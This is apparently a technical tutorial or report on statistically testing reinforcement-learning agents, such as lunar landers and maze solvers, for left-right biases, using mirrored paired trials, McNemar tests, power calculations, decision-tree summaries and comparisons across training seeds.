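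A deterministic equivariant policy makes the same choices with and without the wrapper, so the two runs are identical. This makes it much easier to set a tolerance, because rounding in the simulator affects both runs equally. If the policy chooses at random, the wrapper should swap the probabilities of the two side engines back before the program picks an action, and the program should use the same random number in both runs. Always taking the most probable action would also remove the randomness, but it would test a slightly different policy.

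### The paired test

Suppose a tester runs 500 mirrored pairs and all 1,000 episodes end in a landing. The results, with the wrapped runs converted as above, are:

| Result of the pair | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| One landing on each side | 410 |
| Both landings on the left | 62 |
| Both landings on the right | 28 |

An equivariant policy that chooses without randomness would land once on each side in every pair, so the 90 pairs in which the agent landed on the same side twice show that this policy is not equivariant. If an equivariant policy chose at random, without sharing random numbers between the two trials, it would produce some of these pairs by chance. The number of such pairs does not establish an overall preference for one side, because they could have split evenly, with 45 on the left and 45 on the right.

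The McNemar test, a standard test for matched yes-or-no results, checks whether the split is lopsided. It uses only the pairs that break the expected pattern, known as discordant pairs. If the agent has no overall preference, each discordant pair is equally likely to be a double left or a double right, like a coin toss. With $n_{LL}$ double lefts and $n_{RR}$ double rights, the test statistic is

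$$z = \frac{n_{LL} - n_{RR}}{\sqrt{n_{LL} + n_{RR}}} = \frac{62 - 28}{\sqrt{90}} = 3.58.$$

Without a preference, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

A tester who ignored the pairing would count 62 × 2 + 410 = 534 left landings in 1,000 episodes. Treating these as 1,000 independent coin tosses gives

$$z = \frac{534 - 500}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{34}{15.8} = 2.15,$$

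which would occur about 3 times in 100.

Both calculations have the same numerator, an excess of 34 left landings, but they differ in how much this excess could vary by chance. The initial push largely determines where the lander comes down, so in independent episodes an unlucky run of pushes could produce many extra left landings. Mirroring balances every push with its opposite. Each of the 410 split pairs contributes one left landing, so these pairs affect neither the excess nor its variation. Only the 90 discordant pairs can vary, which gives a standard deviation of √90, or 9.5, instead of 15.8. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2,800 episodes to get the same precision.

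The test has several versions, which can disagree when few pairs are discordant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a medical study in which 8 of 21 pairs were discordant and split 7 to 1. The formula above gives a probability of 0.034, while the traditional exact test gives 0.070. The paper also compares the versions in 9,595 scenarios with a 5% significance level. The formula's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 5% but never exceeded 5.4%, while the exact test was much too conservative. The paper recommends either the formula or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact value. The mid-p version's false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. For the lander, all of these versions give a probability below 0.001.

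The pairs must also be independent. Rerunning a deterministic policy on the same 500 seeds would only duplicate the data. The result applies to this agent alone, because another training run could produce an agent with the opposite preference.

### How many episodes are enough

Before testing, it is worth calculating how many episodes would reveal a bias of a given size. Suppose the agent truly lands on the left 55% of the time and the tester uses independent episodes. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the required number is

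$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

Here 1.96 is the value $z$ must reach to count as significant, 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of tests to reach it, and 0.05 is the distance of a 55/45 split from an even one. Because this distance is squared, detecting a 52.5/47.5 split takes about four times as many episodes as detecting a 55/45 split.

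With mirrored pairs, the number depends on how many pairs are discordant. For the same 55/45 split:

| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 390 | 780 |
| 30% | 230 | 470 |
| 18% (as in the example) | 140 | 280 |
| 12% | 90 | 180 |

If half of the pairs are discordant, the two landings in a pair are almost as unrelated as landings in separate episodes, and pairing has no benefit. A short pilot run is the easiest way to estimate the share of discordant pairs. The free program G*Power can then do the power calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

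The same logic applies to comparing success rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials for each policy. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, though this number again depends on how often the results disagree.

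Finer measurements reduce the number of trials further, because how far left or right the craft lands, or the return of each episode, carries more information than the side alone. According to the same survey, a gap that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures takes only 18 with a continuous score. For returns, the tester subtracts one return from the other in each pair and divides the mean difference by its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 60 points, 500 pairs will usually be enough to detect a return gap of about 7.5 points.

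Simulated episodes are easy to generate, so a tester may keep adding them until the result becomes significant. Checking ten times at the 5% level, after equal batches of data, raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. The tester should either fix the number of pairs in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a test for robot policies that also works with graded scores.

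### Episodes that crash

A crashed lander has no landing side, but if the tester leaves crashes out, a difference in skill between the two sides can look like a preference for one of them. Suppose an agent heads left 500 times and right 500 times, and crashes 50 times on the left and 200 times on the right. That leaves 450 landings on the left and 300 on the right, so 60% of the landings are on the left even though the agent chose both sides equally often.

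It is safer to record the side before the outcome is known, for example when the craft first drops below a certain height. Every episode that gets this low then has a recorded side, whether or not it ends in a crash. Episodes that run out of time or leave the screen should have their own category.

A separate paired test can compare crashes. Each pair has one episode that starts with a leftward push and one that starts with a rightward push. The test ignores pairs in which both episodes crash or both land. Suppose that only the leftward-push episode crashes in 15 pairs, and only the rightward-push episode crashes in 40. The same formula gives $z = (15 - 40)/\sqrt{55} = -3.4$, which is strong evidence that the agent handles rightward pushes less well. This test is useful alongside the return gap because a few extra crashes on one side can account for most of the gap in mean return.

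### Size and significance

A statistically significant bias may still be too small to matter. In 100,000 independent episodes, a split of 50.5% to 49.5% gives a $z$ of 3.2, but few people would care about such a preference. The tester should therefore report the size of the bias with a margin of error. For the 500 pairs above, the estimated share of left landings is 53.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.6% to 55.2%. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, from 50.3% to 56.5%.

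*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) similarly argues against reporting single figures. In its example, one robot policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). How much we can trust these percentages depends heavily on the number of trials, even when they look far apart.

The raw counts are worth reporting too. "Discordant pairs favoured the left by more than two to one" is true of the lander, but it would also be true of 7 pairs against 3. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design scientific instruments, reports its discordant counts for this reason. (It uses the exact McNemar test, which Fagerland and colleagues advise against, so its results are on the cautious side.)

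Testing many measures makes a false positive more likely. A tester could check the landing side, the first leg to touch down, the return gap, the use of each engine, the average tilt and so on. With 20 independent measures and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look biased in an even-handed agent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of measures, so each of the 20 results would need a probability below 0.0025. The paired result above, at 0.0003, meets this threshold, but the pooled result, at 0.03, does not.

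This correction is stricter than necessary when the measures are related, as tilt and engine use are. Mirrored pairs allow a better correction, in which the tester reverses left and right in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, recalculates every measure, and records the largest $z$ in either direction. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the most extreme result tends to be by chance, while preserving the relationships between the measures. Two simpler options are to choose one main measure in advance, or to explore freely with one set of pairs and confirm the finding with another.

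### When possible explanations overlap

Once researchers have established a bias, they often look for the features of a situation that bring it out. These features tend to vary together, which can mislead a statistical analysis. One well-documented case is a maze-solving agent.

Researchers trained the agent, a simulated mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An initial analysis found four distances that seemed to predict its choice. In 2023 Peli re-examined them using 10,000 mazes. Of these, 5,239 contained a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

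Peli tested 11 possible predictors of whether the mouse would reach the cheese, one at a time. Six were more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which was right 71.4% of the time. For all six, the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the distance was shorter. But the predictors were strongly correlated with each other. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them had a correlation of 0.886.

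A regression estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others constant, so it can hardly separate two predictors this similar. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much this overlap adds to the uncertainty, was about 4.6 for both distances, and values above 4 are a common warning sign. At 4.6, the estimated effects are roughly twice as uncertain as they would be without the overlap.

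Overlap between predictors can even reverse the direction of an apparent effect. More steps from the cheese to the corner went with fewer visits to the cheese when that distance was the only predictor, but with more visits in a regression with all six predictors. Peli therefore looked for predictors that kept the same direction across many regressions with different sets of predictors and samples of mazes. Three did so fairly consistently, and together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six.

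Peli considered two of these three influences well supported: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The third, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, had only weak support, because leaving it out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. The fourth distance from the initial analysis turned out to be a statistical artifact. Peli acknowledged that the procedure was not rigorous. He suspected that the third influence would be clearer in the action probabilities at the decision square, the kind of measure that Rachum and colleagues later recommended.

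The most convincing evidence came from editing mazes by hand. Adding steps between the decision square and the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese. These edits separate the effects of step count and straight-line distance, which almost always change together in random mazes.

A mirrored pair is also an edit of this kind, but it reverses the lander's position, sideways speed, tilt and terrain all at once. It can show that the agent treats left and right differently without showing which of these features is responsible. To find out, the tester has to reverse them one at a time, for example by reflecting the terrain and leaving the initial push as it was.

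## Finding a bias that nobody thought to look for

Mirrored trials test for a bias that someone already suspects. Bewley and Lawry were using their lunar lander to try out TripleTree, a general tool for describing how an agent behaves. A difference between left and right appeared in the plots, though they had not been testing for one.

### How TripleTree sorts an agent's experience

TripleTree needs only a record of states, actions and rewards, so it works without access to the agent's network or the simulator's code. The lander's policy was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards a policy for varied actions as well as for a high return. Bewley and Lawry recorded 100,000 observations of the policy in the continuous-throttle version of the task.

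TripleTree also calculates a value and a rate of change for each observation. The value is the total reward the agent collected in the rest of the episode, with later rewards discounted. The rate of change is the next state minus the current one, which shows where the craft is heading.

The program then grows a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the height below 0.5?" Each question splits a group of observations in two, and the final groups are called leaves. Each question tests a single number, so each leaf covers a box in the eight-dimensional state space.

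A good question puts similar observations together. If a group of $n$ observations has variance $I$, and a question splits it into groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$ with variances $I_0$ and $I_1$, the quality of the split is the drop in variance:

$$Q = I - \frac{n_0 I_0 + n_1 I_1}{n}.$$

For example, four observations at heights 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 might have main throttles of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.16. A split at height 0.6 leaves no variance in either group, so its quality is 0.16. A split at height 0.3 leaves one high throttle among the low ones, so its quality is only 0.05. The program tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split with the highest quality.

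Most earlier trees of this kind copied only the agent's actions. TripleTree also calculates the quality of each split for value, $Q_V$, and for rates of change, $Q_D$, and adds the three together:

$$Q^{*} = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A^{\text{root}}} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V^{\text{root}}} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D^{\text{root}}}.$$

Dividing by the variance of the whole dataset, $I^{\text{root}}$, puts the three on the same scale. The weights $\theta$ set their relative importance, and the lander analysis used equal weights. A tree fitted to actions alone would not have shown the main findings, which concern value and movement.

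At each stage, the program splits the leaf with the most remaining variation, weighted by the number of observations it holds. Bewley and Lawry let the tree grow to as many as 1,000 leaves, then chose the 450-leaf version based on errors on separate data. The errors stayed well above zero, particularly for rates of change, so the tree is a rough summary of the agent's behaviour.

### How to read the plots

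The main plots flatten the 450 boxes onto two axes, such as horizontal and vertical position, because people can't visualise all eight dimensions. Many boxes then overlap, so the colour of each small patch of the plot shows a weighted average of the values of the boxes over it. A box's weight is its number of observations multiplied by the fraction of its extent that lies over the patch. Suppose one box has 300 observations, a value of 200 and half its extent over a patch, while another has 50 observations, a value of 100 and its whole extent over the patch. Their weights are 150 and 50, so the patch gets a value of 175.

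The same layout can show the value, the throttles, how often the craft visits each place, or its average movement, drawn as arrows. To look for a directional bias, the reader compares each point with its reflection across the vertical line through the pad. Values should match, and arrows should be mirror images.

Flattening hides the other six features, so two mirrored points may differ in colour because the craft tends to be faster or more tilted on one side, rather than because it handles the same situation differently. Bewley and Lawry therefore also describe slices, which fix the other features at chosen values and show only the boxes that contain those values. Comparing a slice with its mirror image keeps the two situations equivalent.

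A third kind of plot shows simulated paths. The tree records how often the craft moves from each leaf to every other leaf. The program finds the most probable chain of leaves between a given starting leaf and final leaf, then bends a line through the chain until it follows the average direction of movement in each leaf. The agent may never have flown any of these paths exactly.

### What the lander's plots showed

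The flattened plots showed the difference mentioned at the outset: value was higher and the path straighter when the lander approached from the left. The simulated paths showed more clearly that the lander swung wider when it came from the right, and that it occasionally missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle along the ground to the pad. Bewley and Lawry call this shuffling a major source of lost value. The lander had what this report calls a competence gap.

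They also suggest that the side engine might explain the wide approaches from the right. In the engine's plot, a dark band near height 1 indicated that it tended to fire to the left there. They describe the trends in this plot as weaker than the others, and they did not test the idea.

The third finding was that the craft returned directly to upright when it leaned one way but tended to overshoot when it leaned the other way, as a badly tuned controller does. (It is unclear which way is which, because the paper describes the good side as rotated to the left and gives it as angles below 0.5, but in the simulator upright is 0 and positive angles lean left.) Bewley and Lawry concluded that the policy was "chronically asymmetric" despite its high reward.

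### How far to trust the tree

This evidence comes from one agent. The paper reports no significance test, and its text doesn't give the size of the gap in value or how often the craft missed the pad. The paper also assumes the simulator is symmetric. The lander's code contains no obvious reason for a left-right difference, but nobody has published a mirror test of this agent.

The 100,000 observations are also less evidence than they seem, because consecutive observations from one landing are nearly identical. If a landing takes a few hundred steps, the observations come from only a few hundred landings. All three findings come from the same tree and data, so an unusual batch of episodes could have influenced all of them.

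The tree can create asymmetry even when the data are perfectly symmetric. Suppose the best first question is whether the horizontal position is below 0.3. Whether it is below −0.3 would be an equally good question, but only one of them can come first. Every later question then applies to groups that are not mirror images of each other, so the boxes on the left and right may have different shapes and averages.

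To control for this, the analyst adds the mirror image of every observation to the data and grows a second tree. The doubled data are symmetric by construction, so any difference between left and right in the second set of plots comes from the method. If the wide approaches from the right were much more pronounced in the first set than in the second, the tree's lopsidedness could not account for them.

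### Looking at actions in single states

TripleTree summarises thousands of states at once, but a bias can also show up in a single state, as it did for Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. They built agents that choose actions using predictions a person can understand, such as whether the cart in cart-pole will run off the track. Their method splits the difference in estimated value between two actions into contributions from each prediction, which add up exactly to the difference. To keep the explanation short, it then selects the smallest set of contributions in favour of the chosen action that outweighs all those against it. If the contributions are +5, +2 and −3, for example, it selects only the +5, which outweighs the −3 by itself.

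Lin and colleagues looked at a state in which the cart was near the right end of the track and moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. Then they reversed the sign of all four numbers in the state, which put the cart near the left end and moving left. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation now centred on the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how much the left boundary mattered.

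Averaged over ten training runs, these agents ended up performing as well as standard ones, so the learning curves did not reveal the flaw. Lin and colleagues presume that the agent had seldom been in such situations during training. They report only this one pair of states, which proves that the policy was not equivariant but does not establish how often the fault mattered. Flipping every recorded state would show this without new episodes.

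The mirror discrepancy, a mismatch between two actions, shows that the agent treats the sides differently. The explanation's list of contributions also identifies the boundary as what the agent neglects. However, the designer must choose the predictions in advance and build them into the agent, so the method cannot explain an ordinary network after training.

Any network that gives action probabilities allows a broader survey. The researchers who first analysed the maze-solving mouse, whose choices Peli later re-examined, placed it in every square of a maze in turn and drew an arrow with the coordinates

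$$\big(P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}),\; P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})\big).$$

The resulting field of arrows shows the whole policy for that maze at once, without the randomness of individual episodes. Each arrow's horizontal component is the signed measure from the previous section with its sign reversed, calculated for one state instead of averaged. A zero-length arrow can mean either that the mouse stays put or that it goes left and right equally often.

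For the lander, an analyst could plot the difference between the probabilities of firing the two side engines at each horizontal and vertical position, with speeds, tilt and leg contacts set to zero. If the policy is equivariant, the difference is exactly zero along the centre line, and the difference at each point on the left is the negative of the difference at its reflection. A grid of 41 by 31 points takes only 1,271 evaluations of the network. However, the lander is rarely motionless and upright in most of these places, so the earlier warning about unvisited states applies.

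Expectations can still mislead people who look at such pictures. The maze researchers expected the mouse to have one tendency towards the cheese and one towards the top-right corner, so for a while they dismissed everything else as an exception. They later realised that in several mazes the mouse settled well below the corner, and that its goals were more complicated than they had assumed.

### Looking at whole episodes

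Some habits are hard to recognise in any single action. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) grouped stretches of movement rather than single actions. Their task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right. This task is not symmetric because the goal is on one side only, but the method would work on a symmetric task.

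The researchers started the car from 100 combinations of position and speed and recorded the activity of the 64 units in the second-to-last layer of the policy network. They compressed these 64 numbers to 13, cut each episode into segments wherever its course changed sharply, and grouped similar segments. This produced 42 groups, compared with 17 without the compression.

Some groups contained puzzling behaviour. In one episode, the car accelerated right as if to reach the goal directly, then went back for another run-up. Remman and Lekkas suspected a mistake, so they reran the episode with only the first action forced to the left. The return rose from 17 to 22. In another episode, forcing the first three actions to the right raised the return from 37 to 41. The simulation had no randomness, so a single rerun is enough to confirm the mistake from each of these starting states, but it does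 not measure how common such mistakes were.

To find directional biases, this method should be changed to group the recorded states and actions rather than the policy's internal activity. Even an equivariant policy usually has different internal activity in a state and its mirror image, so groups based on that activity would separate left from right whether or not the behaviour was biased. Before grouping, every episode that began with a push to the right should be reflected, so that all the episodes appear to begin with a push to the left. If the policy is equivariant and the environment symmetric, reflected and unreflected episodes should be equally common in every group, apart from chance. If a group such as "misses the pad and shuffles back" contained mostly one kind, the agent would be behaving that way mainly after pushes in one direction.

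Longer and more open-ended tasks need other tools, many of which researchers who study animals already have. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) applied some of these tools to an agent with memory that had to find food and water and avoid predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares. The learning curves showed that the agent survived well, but not how. When the researchers divided its paths into segments, they found that it began each episode by looping out from the starting point and back, each time in a new direction, and later travelled more directly between the food patches it had found. Foraging insects behave similarly. The reward did not specify this pattern, which became visible only in recordings tens of thousands of steps long.

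Another analysis, a regression, showed that the agent tended to return to patches that it had visited recently and that had supplied more food. In only some training runs, it also favoured places where it was less certain of its own position. A third analysis predicted the agent's future position from its internal activity, with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no left-right bias, but they do not seem to have looked for one. Testing for one would require only small additions to their tools. An analyst could count clockwise and anticlockwise loops, or add a term to the regression for whether a patch lies to the agent's left. If that term had a clear effect after accounting for distance, recency and yield, it would indicate a side preference that a count of left turns might miss.

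### Comparing the agent with a slightly better one

Without a correct answer to compare it with, a habit can be hard to notice. Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, supply a comparison by altering the agent. They ask what small change to the policy would bring its average return $J$ to a chosen target, and search for the policy that minimises

$$|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k \, D(\pi_0, \pi).$$

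The first term is the distance from the target. The second measures how far the new action probabilities are from those of the original policy $\pi_0$, and $k$ sets how heavily to penalise the change. (In practice, the algorithm resets the reference policy every few updates, because the penalty would otherwise hold the policy too close to the original to reach the target.)

The lander was a partly trained agent with an average return of about 50. It started slowly, fell quickly in the second half of the descent and landed near the right-hand flag. The version with a target return of 100 came down more evenly and landed slightly further left, between the flags. The version with a target return of −50 landed even further right than the original. A two-legged walker that knelt on its right leg became more upright with a higher target and knelt more deeply with a lower one.

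The comparison draws attention to the landing position and suggests that landing so far to the right reduced the return. It does not prove this, because the speed of descent also changed. Deshmukh and colleagues describe landings from three example terrains and do not tally landing positions, so the tendency to land to the right may be partly due to chance.

This method is much better at finding competence gaps than harmless side preferences. If two sides are equally good, moving the agent from one to the other does not bring the return closer to the target, and the penalty on changes discourages it. A preference that does not affect the return would therefore tend to appear in every version and go unnoticed.

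### Reading a bias from a fitted formula

Published results sometimes already contain evidence of a bias that nobody has discussed. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained lunar landers with three algorithms and fitted simple formulas to their behaviour. Their main charts show the average importance of each feature regardless of whether its effect was positive or negative, so they cannot reveal a directional bias, but the appendix also prints the formulas.

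The useful ones come from logistic regression. They give each action a score, a weighted sum of the eight features plus a constant, and a higher score means a higher probability. The score of the left engine minus that of the right, $d(s)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$d(s) = f_{\text{left}}(s) - f_{\text{right}}(s) = \ln \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{right} \mid s)}.$$

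For an equivariant policy, mirroring the state swaps the two probabilities, so $d(\bar s) = -d(s)$. The four features that change sign under mirroring can have any weights. The constant, height and vertical speed don't change, so their weights must be zero. The two leg features swap, so their weights must add up to zero.

Subtracting the published rows gives the following weights for landers trained with PPO and with A2C, a related algorithm:

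| Term in $d(s)$ | PPO | A2C | Equivariant policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | −2.63 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Height | 6.15 | 3.45 | 0 |
| Vertical speed | 4.60 | 4.57 | 0 |
| Sum of the two leg weights | 2.63 | −3.90 | 0 |
| Horizontal position | 21.9 | −4.39 | any |
| Horizontal speed | 39.2 | 34.1 | any |
| Angle | −84.0 | −125.5 | any |
| Angular speed | −77.1 | −48.8 | any |

This would be meaningless if the rows were in the wrong order. Qian and colleagues work through an example state for PPO, and putting its features into the rows reproduces their four scores to within about 0.03. The A2C table has no worked example, but its signs match those in the PPO table. In both tables, the score for the left engine rises with rightward speed and falls with angle, the score for the right engine does the reverse, and the score for the main engine rises steeply when the craft is falling.

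The two formulas also differ in how well they imitate their agents. When Qian and colleagues used the formulas to fly the lander, the PPO formula kept 99.1% of the original agent's return, and the A2C formula only 44.9%. The 3.45 and 4.57 in the A2C column may therefore be poor evidence about the A2C network, so the PPO column deserves more attention.

The size of a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's typical values. The table below uses the height and vertical speed from each of the paper's three example states for PPO, with the craft assumed to be centred, upright and not moving sideways. These states are neutral, so an equivariant policy would use the two side engines equally.

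| Height | Vertical speed | $d(s)$ | Left engine | Right engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.374 | −0.580 | +3.15 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.630 | −0.205 | +0.30 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.455 | −0.170 | −0.61 | 13% | 24% |

In the highest state, the formula makes the left engine 23 times as likely as the right, but this hardly matters because the main engine almost always fires there. Lower down, the constant and the height term largely cancel, leaving a modest preference that switches from the left engine to the right at a height just under 0.6. Anyone who looked only at the weight of 6.15 would expect a much stronger and more consistent bias.

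The worked example contains a larger asymmetry. When the craft is to the right of the pad and drifting left towards it, the formula gives about 39% to the left engine, 28% to the main engine and 30% to the right engine. In the mirrored state, it gives 91% to the main engine. The mirror discrepancy is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The subtraction missed most of this because it compares only the side engines. A separate check must confirm that the difference between the scores for the main engine and for doing nothing has no terms for horizontal position, horizontal speed, angle or angular speed.

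An equivariant agent could have produced such a formula only by chance. In a symmetric environment, its data would contain each state and its mirror image equally often, with mirrored actions. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best fit, so the forbidden terms would be zero apart from sampling noise. Qian and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes for each agent, which should keep the noise fairly small, but they do not publish margins of error. Refitting the formula to random resamples of whole episodes would provide them.

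Even a clear result would apply directly only to the formula, and a fitted formula can behave quite differently from the network it was fitted to. For an agent trained with DQN, the formula matched the agent's action in 73% of states but scored nearly twice its return. The next step would be to give the original PPO network the example state and its reflection, and compare the actions.

### Testing the pattern on fresh episodes

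Someone exploring data looks in many places and remembers the most striking result. Suppose the 450 leaves of a tree form 225 independent mirrored pairs, with no true difference in any pair. The largest $z$ among the 225 would typically be about 3, which would look like strong evidence if only that pair had been tested. Choosing the plot, axes and features by eye adds more uncounted comparisons.

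A pattern found this way is a hypothesis and needs to be tested on episodes that were not used to find it. Before the test, the analyst should write down the measure, the expected direction and the number of episodes. For the lander that Bewley and Lawry studied, the hypothesis might be that the craft first touches the ground outside the flags more often after a push to the right than after the mirrored push to the left. The analyst can then test this for that agent by running mirrored pairs with new environment seeds and applying the paired test described earlier.

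The new estimate will usually be smaller than the original, because chance tends to inflate the most striking pattern found in a search. It is safer to run enough episodes to detect a bias perhaps half the size of the original estimate.

When new episodes are hard to collect, the analyst can set aside some existing ones before exploring the rest. The split must keep each episode whole. If individual observations are split at random, nearly identical moments from the same landing end up in both sets, and a pattern that occurred by chance in that landing will seem to be confirmed.

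## Telling one agent's accident from a tendency of the training recipe

Confirming a bias on fresh episodes shows that one agent has it. Anyone who plans to retrain that agent, or who suspects the algorithm of causing the bias, also needs to know whether the training recipe tends to produce it. The recipe is the algorithm, network, settings and environment, which stay the same across training runs that differ only in their seed.

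Suppose a lander comes down on the left in 650 of 1,000 episodes. This agent's true share of left landings is very probably between 62% and 68%. But all 1,000 episodes used the same weights from a single training run, so they are a sample of one for judging the training recipe. Training with another seed might produce a lander that comes down on the left 35% of the time.

Bewley and Lawry likewise examined a single lander, so their results leave open whether landers that do better from the right are equally common.

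How strongly a training recipe's agents are biased is separate from whether they favor the same side. Measuring either one requires several agents, each trained with a different seed.

### Twelve landers from one recipe

Suppose someone trains 12 landers that differ only in their seed and records 200 independent landings from each. The numbers of left landings are

131, 72, 118, 64, 140, 95, 59, 127, 83, 136, 70 and 105.

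They add up to 1,200 out of 2,400, so the pooled share is exactly 50%. A tester who looked only at this figure would find nothing wrong.

The individual counts vary far too much for even-handed agents, though. Such an agent would average 100 left landings, with a variance of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50. The dispersion statistic compares each count $x_i$ with these values:

$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(x_i - 100)^2}{50}.$$

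The first agent contributes 31²/50 = 19.2, and the total is 198. If all the agents were unbiased, each would contribute about 1, and the total would be about 12 and exceed 33 only once in a thousand experiments. Ten of the 12 counts also fall outside the range from 86 to 114, which would contain about 95% of an unbiased agent's results. So almost every agent is biased, but six lean left and six lean right.

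To estimate how strong the biases typically are, the tester can remove the variation that comes from having only 200 landings per agent. The 12 shares have a standard deviation of 15.0 points, and chance in the landings alone would produce one of about 3.5 points. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about √(15.0² − 3.5²) = 14.6 points for the agents' true shares.

A left-right bias in the training recipe would shift the average across agents, so each agent counts as one observation. The standard error of the average is 15.0/√12 = 4.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The data show no sign of a shared bias, but they can't rule out a modest one. Testing four times as many agents would halve the standard error, while even unlimited landings from each current agent would only reduce it to 4.2 points.

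Treating the 2,400 landings as independent coin tosses would give a standard error of only 1.0 percentage point. This mistake is called pseudoreplication, and when agents differ this much, it would make a recipe with no lean appear significantly biased about 64% of the time.

Testing all the agents on the same 200 starting states saves effort, but if those states happen to include more pushes to the left, every agent could seem to lean left. Pairing each state with its mirror image prevents this. The formula should then use each agent's own number of discordant pairs instead of 50.

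### When the agents lean the same way

Now suppose a second recipe produces 12 landers with the following left counts:

118, 109, 124, 131, 112, 121, 106, 127, 115, 119, 110 and 124.

All 12 of these agents lean left, though four would pass as unbiased if judged alone. The pooled left share is 59%, with a confidence interval from about 56.5% to 61.5% when each agent counts as one observation.

The dispersion statistic alone would not distinguish the two recipes, because it is far above 12 for both. It is the sum of $12(\bar x - 100)^2/50$, where $\bar x$ is the average count, and $\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2/50$. The first term measures the lean the agents share, and the second measures the differences between them.

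| | First recipe | Second recipe | Expected from even-handed agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared lean | 0 | 78 | 1 |
| Differences between agents | 198 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 198 | 91 | 12 |

Agents from the first recipe are strongly biased, but in no consistent direction. The second recipe produces moderately biased agents that are nearly alike, so retraining with a new seed would probably reproduce the same bias.

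A sign test is a simpler check that uses only the direction of each agent's lean. If left and right leans are equally likely, the probability that $n$ agents all lean the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^n$. This is 6.3% for five agents and 3.1% for six, so at least six agents are needed to get below the usual 5% level. If one agent leans the other way, the test needs at least nine agents in total, and if two do, it needs at least 12. For the second recipe, the probability is 1 in 2,048.

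A significant result requires at least six agents, all leaning the same way. If 80% of a recipe's agents lean left, six of them will all agree only 26% of the time, and a tester needs about 20 agents for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the tester chose which direction to test based on an earlier agent, five new agents that all lean that way are enough.

*Emergence and Stabilization of Hemispheric Specialization Under Symmetric Developmental Conditions* (2026) describes a simulation of evolution that illustrates how both kinds of result arise. Each simulated creature had a left and a right channel that smoothed the same image over a narrow or wide area. Selection favoured creatures whose two channels responded differently, but neither direction had an advantage. All 40 independent lineages became lopsided, 22 with the wider channel on the right and 18 with it on the left. Strengthening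 the right channel's signal by 1% and weakening the left's by 1% changed the split to 30 to 10. This slight asymmetry in the set-up was enough to give the lineages a shared tendency towards one side, although a quarter of them still went the other way.

The same simulation also shows that a sign test can mislead. In one variation, with exact symmetry and larger mutations, 20 lineages split 15 to 5. A sign test gives this split a p-value of 0.04, but the model had no built-in direction, so the imbalance must be due to chance. Across all five symmetric batches, the split was 66 to 54, which is consistent with chance.

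### Changing only the seed

Experiments with real training runs show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the seed. In 2022 researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally went to the gem, which suggested that it preferred colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) used a simpler maze that cut the computing time for a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, making it possible to train more than 1,000 agents.

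The first experiment trained 100 agents to find the yellow line. The agents differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. Every agent was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes to record which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time in a check with an invisible object, so a choice rate of 80% counted as a full preference.

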